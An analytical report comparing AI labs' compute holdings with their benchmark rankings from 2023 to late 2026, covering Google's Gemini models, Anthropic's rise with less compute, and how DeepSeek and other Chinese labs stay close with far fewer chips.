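Outsiders don't know how many of their chips Microsoft and Amazon give to their in-house AI teams, so the weakness of those teams' models is little evidence of what a lab could do with all the chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that the teams may now have a lot of compute. If they do, their results would be a better test of whether compute produces strong models than a comparison based on the companies' total holdings.

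## Has the largest chip fleet given Google the lead?

Google has taken first place several times but never kept it for long. It has probably owned more AI compute than any other company since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so its record shows how much a very large fleet has helped one company over several years. Its lead in chips was narrower at the end of 2024, when Google owned about 1.36 million H100e and Meta 0.83 million. Microsoft probably had about 1.1 million H100e in Nvidia chips, judging by Microsoft's and Google's shares of Nvidia's sales.

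The table compares each of Google's main releases with the best model any other lab had released by then. The scores come from the September 2026 ECI data, and the gaps are in whole points.

| Google model | Release | ECI | Best rival | Google's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | May 2023 | 114.7 | GPT-4, 126.2 | −11 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | December 2023 | 116.9 | GPT-4, 126.2 | −9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 127.2 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | −2 |
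| Gemini 1.5 Pro (update) | September 2024 | 132.7 | o1-mini, 136.6 | −4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (update) | February 2025 | 135.8 | o1, 142.7 | −7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | o1, 142.7 | +2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | +3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | −2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 154.4 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | −7 |
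| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | 157.1 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | −5 |

### From PaLM 2 to Gemini 3 Pro

Google had a reason to compete in 2023, because its leaders saw products such as ChatGPT as an existential threat to the search business, according to Epoch AI. Yet PaLM 2, which Google released two months after GPT-4, trailed it by 11 points, or almost two years of progress at the pace of the time. The gap is uncertain because few benchmark results exist for PaLM 2, and the top of the 90% range for its score just reaches GPT-4's central score. In December, Gemini 1.0 Pro was still nine points behind. It was the middle size in its family, and Epoch AI has no score for the largest, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so Google's best model may have been closer.

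By May 2024 Google had almost caught up. Gemini 1.5 Pro came out a day after GPT-4o and scored less than two points below it. An update that September made Gemini 1.5 Pro the best non-reasoning model, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning models twelve days earlier, and the field was moving to that method. By February 2025 Google was seven points behind again.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, put Google in first place on 31 March 2025. OpenAI's o3 took the lead 16 days later. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead by a wider margin that November and held it for 23 days.

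### Falling behind in 2026

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis index in February 2026 with a score of 57, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It came first in six of the ten categories, including agentic coding.

It did not stay competitive in that area. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave agentic tasks more weight in its index and replaced some tests with harder ones. By late September, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 30 on the index. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, it scored 4%, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64%. The model had not changed, so its fall from 57 to 30 on the index came entirely from the new tests. But Google was also losing ground on the ECI, which places old and new tests on one scale.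 Its best score there did not rise between February and late July, while the record rose from 156 to 162. The gap reached eight points, the widest since September 2024.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded in July that there was room to improve in agentic coding, according to Webull. He told investors that the next generation of frontier models would need "much larger base models", and that Google had started its most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4 (The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger base models*).

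### The Gemini 4 models

In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave mid-June 2027 as its median release date for Gemini 4 and thought a 2026 release very unlikely. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and opened it to everyone on 13 October, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) by Google's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model 53 points on the version of the index then in use, level with GPT-6 Astra and 12 points above Google's best Flash model. The model scored 50 on the harder version 5 of the index, introduced on 27 October, and 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.

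A day later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 and took first place. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), it led on four of the nine tests, mostly in science, knowledge and complex reasoning. It did not lead in coding, and on a separate index of coding agents it came second to Claude Opus 5.5, by 59 to 62. Only selected users had access to Carbon at that point. Google's best model for everyone else was still Argon, eight points below Opus 5.5.

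On 16 October, after Argon's release, FutureSearch revised its forecast and expected a Gemini model to top the index around November 2027. Carbon topped it twelve days after that revision, but both Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had overtaken it by 17 November, less than three weeks later.

Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November, available to the public from the start, and came third behind those two models with 61 points. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) also reports that it scored 59 on the coding-agent index, against 58 for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Neon cost $6.86 per task on that index, compared with $15.47 for Fable and $12.61 for Opus. Google had therefore drawn level with Anthropic on coding agents, the area where Google's models had been weakest.

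### What Google's own chips save

TPUs make Google's compute cheap as well as plentiful. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on a TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, a chip of similar speed. Google also avoids paying a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI infers from these two savings that Google DeepMind's compute costs less than $1 per H100e-hour. Epoch assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 on long rental contracts in 2025. A billion dollars a year would run more than 114,000 H100e at Google's cost, but about 85,000 at the middle of Meta's range.

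The saving applies to about three-quarters of Google's fleet, since the rest is Nvidia hardware. It comes mainly from the lower price of the chips. Google's TPUs deliver only about 7% more compute per megawatt than the mix of Nvidia chips OpenAI uses, so they help much less with a shortage of electricity than with a shortage of money.

Cheap chips may have given Google DeepMind more R&D compute than OpenAI, which led the ECI for most of 2025. OpenAI was using the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s for R&D at the end of that year, and Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that DeepMind was using more.

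Customers do not always benefit from this advantage. Argon produced 62,000 tokens per task on the September index, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra, so at standard prices Argon cost about 1.2 times as much for the same score. Prices are a poor guide to Google's costs because they include a profit margin that Google chooses. But a lab can lose much of what it saves on chips if its models need twice as many tokens to do the same work.

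### Who else wants the chips

Google Cloud gets about half of Google's machine-learning compute, and Alphabet's finance chief expected its share to be slightly more than half in 2026. Pichai has described a similar split for capital spending, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*.

SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* (GCP is Google's cloud business) blames these sales for Gemini's troubles. It argues that Google lacked conviction and sold enormous amounts of compute to Gemini's fiercest competitors on long contracts, with no prospect of getting it back for DeepMind. It says Meta and SpaceX have found ways to rent out spare chips and reclaim them when their researchers need more.

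Google's sales of computing power explain part of its gap in 2026, but probably less than half. On Epoch AI's central estimates, cloud work unrelated to DeepMind used about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If DeepMind had had that compute too, its total would have been 1.7 times as large, and about 1.5 times OpenAI's. By Ho and colleagues' estimate of how capability rises with compute, the increase would have been worth about two months of progress. Google was between four and five months behind Claude Fable 5 in August. The sales could have widened the gap by more than two months because some of the compute went to Anthropic, though cloud revenue also helps pay for Google's fleet.

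Google's other products compete with DeepMind for the other half and also influence which models Google builds. Semafor argues that Google can transform services such as email and maps without the most capable models, and that running those models in all its products would be "astronomically expensive". Pichai has said that customers want the Flash models for their balance of performance and cost. With billions of users, Google therefore has good reason to focus on fast, cheap models, and nearly everything it released between March and September 2026 was of that kind. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling the best model.

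Organisation seems to have played a part too, though outsiders can't measure it. Argon followed months of delays and a leadership shake-up at DeepMind, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Epoch AI also mentions industry observers who think Google's confidence in DeepMind weakened during 2026.

### What Google credits for its recovery

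In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* found that AI had produced "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work, but humans remain involved.

At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu gave AI more credit for the lab's progress, telling the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in its recent gains and faster releases. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI systems that help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but around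 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

Both statements can be true if AI speeds up coding but research as a whole is still limited by how long experiments take. AI may also have helped more with Carbon and Neon than with Argon. But Google has an interest in both messages. A safety report is reassuring if it finds that AI research is not accelerating, while the prospect of self-improving AI helps justify Alphabet's plan to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. According to The Next Web, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called self-improvement a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that current revenue can't support the spending.

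Even if Kavukcuoglu is right, compute is still part of the explanation, because the AI systems that write code and generate data also run on chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have such systems too, so Google would gain an advantage only if it used its own more heavily or more effectively.

### Did the compute work late, weakly or not at all?

There is a reasonable case that Google's compute helped it, but only after a delay. Alphabet's spending in a category that is mainly shared AI research rose only from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024, then jumped to $16.8 billion in 2025 and an annual rate of about $22 billion in early 2026. Pichai said in July that Google needed larger base models, and within four months its models were back in the top three. If Argon came from the training run Pichai described, though, it reached its first users only about ten weeks after that announcement.

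DeepMind's compute nearly quadrupled during 2025, yet Google was seven to eight points behind the leader from late April 2026 until August. A simple delay between buying chips and releasing better models doesn't fit these dates. Google seems to have had the chips well before it released a large model that made good use of them.

The record fits a weaker effect better. Between May 2024 and August 2026, Google never fell more than about nine and a half ECI points behind the leader, and it recovered each time. Compute probably helped, since a lab with many chips can still start a very large project after another fails or is delayed. But Anthropic never fell more than about eight and a half points behind in the same period, even though it probably had less compute than DeepMind at the end of both 2024 and 2025. A lab therefore did not need a fleet as large as Google's to stay that close.

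Compute did not decide who led. Google went from 11 points behind to three ahead and then to eight behind, though it probably owned the most compute throughout. DeepMind's own compute may have varied more than Google's total, and the estimates for 2024 are too wide to rule that out. But OpenAI appears to have had about as much compute as DeepMind, and it held first place for far longer.

Gemini 4 is the best evidence so far that Google's compute could have a stronger effect on its ranking. But two rivals overtook Carbon within three weeks, and Google was still in third place in early December. If Google's larger base models are the start of a delayed advantage, it should be able to hold first place through several of its rivals' releases in 2027, which it has never done.

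## How did Anthropic reach the front with less compute than OpenAI?

Anthropic took first place in June 2026 with less compute than OpenAI, but probably with more than most other labs. By Epoch AI's central estimates, it ranked third in compute at the end of 2025, using 68% as much as OpenAI, and its cloud bill for the year was 42% of OpenAI's. A gap of that size amounts to only about six weeks of progress, so Anthropic did not need much better methods to pass OpenAI. It also kept a larger share of its compute for research than OpenAI did, which made up for part of the gap.

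### Anthropic's place since 2023

The table compares Anthropic's main releases with the best model any other lab had released by the same date. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI data.

| Anthropic model | Release | ECI | Best rival | Anthropic's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 119.5 | GPT-4, 126.2 | −6.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | GPT-4, 126.2 | +0.3 |
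| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | GPT-4o, 128.8 | +1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (update) | October 2024 | 134.3 | o1-mini, 136.6 | −2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | o1, 142.7 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | o3, 147.1 | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | −3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2 | −1.2 |
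| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | −4.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | +0.8 |

Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4, which had held it for a year, though the gap between them was much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. It led for 40 days. Claude 3.5 Sonnet later led for 84 days, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

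Anthropic had far less compute than OpenAI before these early leads. Epoch AI's Josh You puts its spending on compute and infrastructure in 2023 at $433 million in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That would rent about 16,000 H100s for the year at about $3 an hour, the usual price in 2023. Even if Anthropic's fleet had grown to twice that size by December, it would have been about a third of OpenAI's 103,000 H100 equivalents. But Claude 3 Opus only had to match a model that OpenAI had released a year earlier.

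Anthropic did not lead again for 21 months. Claude Fable 5 then held first place until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on both the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index.

Anthropic's models sometimes scored high in mid-2026 even though users were dissatisfied with them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes a period when the models' practical quality was poor compared with that of rivals, and reports that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Yet Opus 5 scored 161.6 on the ECI in July, less than a point below the record at the time.

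### How much is there to explain?

Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro but came out 47 days later. The frontier rises by about 1.8 points in that time, so Fable 5 was about four weeks behind OpenAI's model relative to the trend. By Ho and colleagues' estimate of how capability rises with compute, Anthropic's smaller supply should have put it about six weeks behind. On this comparison, Anthropic got only about 1.1 times as much out of each unit of compute as OpenAI did.

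GPT-5.5 Pro does more computation for each answer than the standard GPT-5.5, which scored 158.7, almost four points less than Fable 5. If the comparison uses the standard model, Anthropic was about seven weeks ahead relative to the trend instead of six weeks behind, and each unit of its compute was worth about 2.4 units of OpenAI's.

Even a factor of 2.4 is much smaller than the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found among models from the same developer. A lab's best models probably vary less in efficiency, but ordinary luck with one training project could explain much of Anthropic's advantage in June.

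Anthropic also lacked this advantage six months earlier, at the end of 2025. OpenAI was then three to four months ahead, depending on whether its Pro model is counted, while its extra compute should have been worth about two months at most. Any explanation therefore has to account for both Anthropic's strong position in 2024 and its improvement in 2026.

### More of the compute for research

Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so R&D made up 60% of the two combined. OpenAI's R&D share was about half, or roughly $8 billion. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative because they rest on press reports and it calculated the inference cost from a reported profit margin.

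If the same shares applied to the chips each lab had in December 2025, Anthropic would have had about 720,000 H100e for R&D and OpenAI about 900,000. OpenAI had 1.5 times as much total compute as Anthropic, but would have had only 1.25 times as much for R&D. The difference equals about three weeks of progress, or less than one ECI point.

Newer figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that compute cost Anthropic $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that most of this went to R&D and an estimated share of less than a third to serving customers. Anthropic's R&D compute therefore cost more in those six months than in all of 2025.

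Anthropic could afford this because its customers paid well for the compute they used. Its revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion, roughly four times the most it could have spent serving customers in the whole half-year. In 2025, its revenue was only 1.7 times its inference cost. OpenAI has to serve around a billion users, so it is less free to move chips from products to research.

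There is no matching split for OpenAI in 2026, so we don't know whether the difference between the two labs' research shares has grown. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute that year. If half of that went to R&D, OpenAI probably still had more research compute than Anthropic.

### Concentration on text and code

OpenAI also developed image and video generators, which Anthropic did not. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its research compute went to this work, but if it was a fifth at the end of 2025, the two labs had about the same amount of compute for other research.

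Anthropic also concentrated on business customers, especially programmers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead in the AI race largely to its early focus on companies. Parekh, in *AI*, a newsletter post about Anthropic's compute shortage, credits the popularity of its coding agent, Claude Code, and a newer product called Cowork.

This is better evidence about sales than about capability. Lee's scores by subject suggest that Anthropic's models are strongest in programming, but coding skill alone would not have put Fable 5 in first place on the ECI. The focus on coding may have helped indirectly, because coding customers brought in revenue that paid for research in general.

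### Chips from several makers

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, Nvidia's chips and now AMD's. Software written for one kind of chip usually needs a lot of work before it runs well on another. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the system Anthropic built to decide which jobs run on which chips and in which company's cloud. Anthropic says the system took "years of significant investment" and that it lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

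Anthropic got so much compute for its money partly because it used chips that cost less than Nvidia's, but the cheaper chips don't explain how it turned that compute into a better model. Supporting several kinds of chip also takes engineering time that a lab with only Nvidia chips could use for other work.

Anthropic may not have chosen this mix entirely freely. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality compute because OpenAI was reserving so much of the best supply.

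### Staff

Anthropic could have made up for having fewer chips by having better researchers or keeping them longer. There is little public evidence for either. Meta's first recruits for its new lab came mostly from OpenAI, which hints that Anthropic was better at keeping its researchers, but the group was small and OpenAI is a natural place to recruit from.

Anthropic's leadership looks stable. Anthropic says that after the share offering, its seven co-founders will together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Stable leadership may have spared it the kind of management trouble that Patel and colleagues blame for Meta's failed training run, but it does not show how many researchers have left.

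If Anthropic did have better staff, it probably didn't get them by outspending OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that all of Anthropic's expenses other than compute came to about $2.9 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent $19 billion on R&D, of which about $11 billion went to things other than compute. The two companies may account for pay in shares differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

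Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI in May 2026. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's researchers are more productive, because a popular product and expensive subscriptions can also raise revenue per employee.

### Claude as a research tool

Anthropic's researchers can use Claude to write code, run experiments and prepare training data. If Claude is better at this than rival models, each improvement could help Anthropic make the next one sooner. Mowshowitz reads this process, called "closing the loop" in the filing, as the core of the business plan. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

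That describes what Anthropic hopes to do and doesn't show how much Claude has already sped up its research. Epoch AI suggests that the high revenue per employee at both Anthropic and OpenAI could reflect productivity gains from AI, but this doesn't show that Anthropic gained more than OpenAI.

Claude Code explains Anthropic's position in 2026 better than its position in earlier years. Anthropic first released it in February 2025, so it can't explain the leads of 2024. After that release, AI agents became much more capable, and Anthropic's position improved. But OpenAI and Google had coding agents too, so Claude Code may have given Anthropic little advantage over them.

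### Too little compute for its customers

In 2026, Anthropic didn't have enough compute to meet demand. Axios reports that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and that when Anthropic capped use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been wary of buying more compute, saying there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. He signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take on capacity he might not be able to pay for.

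The shortage arose partly because Anthropic kept so much compute for research. Moving a tenth of its total compute from R&D to customers in the first half of 2026 would have increased customer capacity by at least 30%. Anthropic did make some concessions in research too. A source told Axios that it schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

Anthropic then spent $5 billion on short-term compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the company's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million to those purchases. It had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The short-term compute cost far more than similar capacity on contracts of several years, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Anthropic's compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58%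 in the third.

Anthropic also presents compute as a limit on its models as well as its sales. Forlini reports that in the filing, it tells investors that building frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". It buys most of that compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its competitors, and warns that they could put their own needs first. Companies list every plausible risk in such documents, so the warning is not strong evidence by itself. But Anthropic has acted on it by leasing data centres more directly and increasing its compute spending faster than OpenAI has.

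By the time it released Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic may have had almost as much compute as OpenAI. It spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, while OpenAI's commitment for 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity and OpenAI's spending was probably rising through the year. Still, making do with fewer chips may explain less of Fable 5.2's record than it did of Claude 3 Opus's in 2024.

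## How do DeepSeek and other Chinese labs stay close with far less compute?

Chinese labs get good results from limited compute, but they have not reached the frontier. No Chinese model has held the highest ECI score, and the best ones have usually trailed by about half a year. A lab that uses the leaders' methods with a tenth of their compute should trail by roughly that much. It is harder to explain how labs that can run so few experiments keep their methods nearly as good as the leaders'.

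### The gap in compute and the gap in capability

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Both labs had to publish detailed accounts because they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI's figures from those accounts cover nine months for MiniMax and six for Z.ai, so the table shows them scaled up to a full year.

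| Lab | R&D compute, 2025 | Inference compute, 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4,100 million | $2,700 million | $6,800 million |
| Z.ai | $366 million | $18 million | $384 million |
| MiniMax | $189 million | $51 million | $240 million |

Z.ai's budget for research compute was about an eleventh of Anthropic's, and MiniMax's was less than a twentieth. The true gaps may be somewhat smaller, since the two Chinese companies' spending could have risen later in the year.

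For DeepSeek, outsiders have to compare individual training runs. Its reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch AI's guess for OpenAI's o1 is ten times that. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little extra compute for reasoning training. The gap was no smaller a year later, when Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, was 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its rough figure for GPT-5 was about 16 times that.

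The capability gap is much easier to measure. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The table shows the best model from each of five Chinese labs in Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, when the record was 162.5. The last column compares each model with the trend line on its release date.

| Model | Lab | Release | ECI | Months behind the trend |
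|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 156.4 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (update) | DeepSeek | August 2026 | 155.2 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.0 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 147.8 | 12 |

Other measures make the gap look smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But a percentage difference in scores is a poor guide to how many months behind a lab is. Kimi K3's ECI score was also only 3% below the record, a difference equivalent to months of progress.

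The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the leading US models on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to agents and short coding tasks, which labs can train for directly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

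A lag of this size is close to what you would expect from the difference in compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the compute is equivalent to about seven or eight months of progress, or roughly eight ECI points. The match may be partly luck, since the estimate comes from a few Llama models and the compute gap has not always been tenfold. But it suggests that Chinese labs don't need to be vastly more efficient than American ones to stay this close.

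### What V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek released V3, a non-reasoning language model, on 26 December 2024. It scored 133.1, two points below Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model at the time, and seven points above the original GPT-4, which had used about six times as much training compute. V3's weights were open, so outsiders could check how well it worked.

R1 followed less than four weeks later. DeepSeek made it by training V3 to reason, and it scored three points below o1. OpenAI had shown the first reasoning models only four months earlier and had kept their full chains of thought hidden from users. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI labs would need so many chips.

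Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, is a better comparison for R1 than o1, because Epoch AI is more confident in its estimate of Claude's training compute. Anthropic used about eight times as much compute as DeepSeek, and its model scored two points higher. If the two labs' methods were equally good, that much extra compute should have added seven or eight points. DeepSeek therefore got something like four or five times as much out of each unit of training compute. This calculation counts only the training of the finished model and leaves out DeepSeek's experiments and whatever its models learned from text that other labs' models had written.

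### What the $5.6 million left out

Much of the excitement about DeepSeek was over the $5.576 million training cost given in its V3 technical report. DeepSeek calculated this figure from 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips.

DeepSeek's report that it pre-trained V3 in 2.66 million chip-hours is believable. The model's size and the length of its training text imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip had to average about 340 trillion operations a second. That is 35% of an H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers and less than 20% of its 8-bit peak, both of which are ordinary rates.

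But the figure covered only the final run, as DeepSeek noted in its report. It excluded earlier research, experiments with designs, methods and data, salaries, and the price of buying a cluster instead of renting one. Many news stories presented the figure as R1's cost, although it also left out the reasoning training that produced R1. Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. Z.ai's accounts give an idea of how much research can add. The company spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, about 33 times the cost of V3's final run.

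DeepSeek had far more chips than the 2,048 it used for V3. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. The estimate included around 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with the rest being H20s, which do arithmetic at about 15% of an H100's speed. Together, these equal roughly 25,000 H100e, or about a fifteenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2024. DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate, but if it is right, DeepSeek was a well-funded lab with a moderate amount of compute.

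DeepSeek plans to start pre-training its next frontier model on a Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at the end of 2026, according to a report in The Information cited in Huxiu's *政策、竞争两头夹击，国模未来看昇腾？* (2026). Keeping ten thousand of these chips communicating without breakdowns is a bigger difficulty than the speed of each chip. According to Huxiu, Chinese chips are good enough for inference but unproven for frontier training, and the full results of the project won't be clear until 2028.

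### From R1 to V4

DeepSeek has never again come as close to the frontier as it did with R1.

| Model | Release | ECI | Months behind the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 7 |
| R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 2 |
| R1 (update) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7 |
| V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | 9 |
| V4 Pro (update) | August 2026 | 155.2 | 8 |

DeepSeek's jump from V3 to R1 came when reasoning training was new and nobody had yet used it on a very large scale, so a lab that understood it could gain a lot with little compute. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 was already seven points ahead of R1. Richer labs probably pulled away because they could put much more compute into the same method.

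DeepSeek still made impressive progress: V3.2 used only about 25% more training compute than V3 but scored 13 points higher, slightly more than the frontier rose in that year. Part of that gain was a one-off from adding reasoning. Compared with R1, which was already a reasoning model, V3.2 gained about seven points with almost the same compute, while the frontier rose 12.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out a day after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and scored 12 points lower. Two other Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1, scored slightly higher than V4 Pro, though the ranges overlap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro that month and put it about eight months behind the frontier, close to the nine-month gap on the ECI trend. An update in August, less than four months after V4 Pro's release, scored six points higher and moved DeepSeek up to third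 among Chinese labs.

DeepSeek's newest releases compete more on price. V4.1-Flash came out in September 2026, and an October update cut the cost of an agent task from 3.3 yuan to 1.3 yuan. Huxiu describes the model as cheaper and better at coding, but not a frontier breakthrough.

### Original algorithms

A lab with few chips can keep up by inventing better methods than its rivals. Epoch AI gives two DeepSeek inventions as examples. One is GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades several attempts at a problem against each other, which removes the need to train a second model to judge them. The other is multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs.

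As a language model processes a text, it stores data about earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process them again for each new one. In the standard design, each layer stores a separate set of numbers for each of its attention heads, the parts that pick out different relationships between tokens. For a long text, this data can fill a chip's memory while the chip still has computing capacity to spare. With multi-head latent attention (MLA), each layer stores a single compressed set of numbers for each token and derives what every head needs from it.

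DeepSeek has reported that V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 of an H100's 80 gigabytes instead of 52. Later designs store much less, about 890 bytes per token for V4.1-Flash according to Huxiu. The saving mainly helps with inference, including the long practice attempts that models generate during reasoning training.

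A shortage of chips may encourage such inventions. A lab with little compute has more reason to try a risky idea that could save a lot of it, while a rich lab loses far more when an experiment fails on a huge training run. Z.ai's latest model fits this pattern. The company released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large.

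Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that this route favours labs with less compute. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and labs use most of their compute for experiments. Some of the most valuable ideas also help more in larger training runs. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute, though Epoch AI acknowledges that discovering them may not have required much.

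Rich labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI finds that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

Inventions also spread, especially when a lab publishes them, as DeepSeek does. Moonshot used DeepSeek's attention method, MLA, in Kimi K2, and American labs can use it too. If both sides adopt a method that halves the compute a model needs, a lab with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

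### Copying what works

Repeating a discovery takes less compute than making it, because the follower already knows that the idea works and can skip many dead ends. Methods also spread between labs as researchers talk to each other, change jobs and reconstruct techniques from published hints.

Epoch AI gives an example from outside language models. Within seven months of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, from a general description of the design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half as much compute. Several labs likewise built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less compute.

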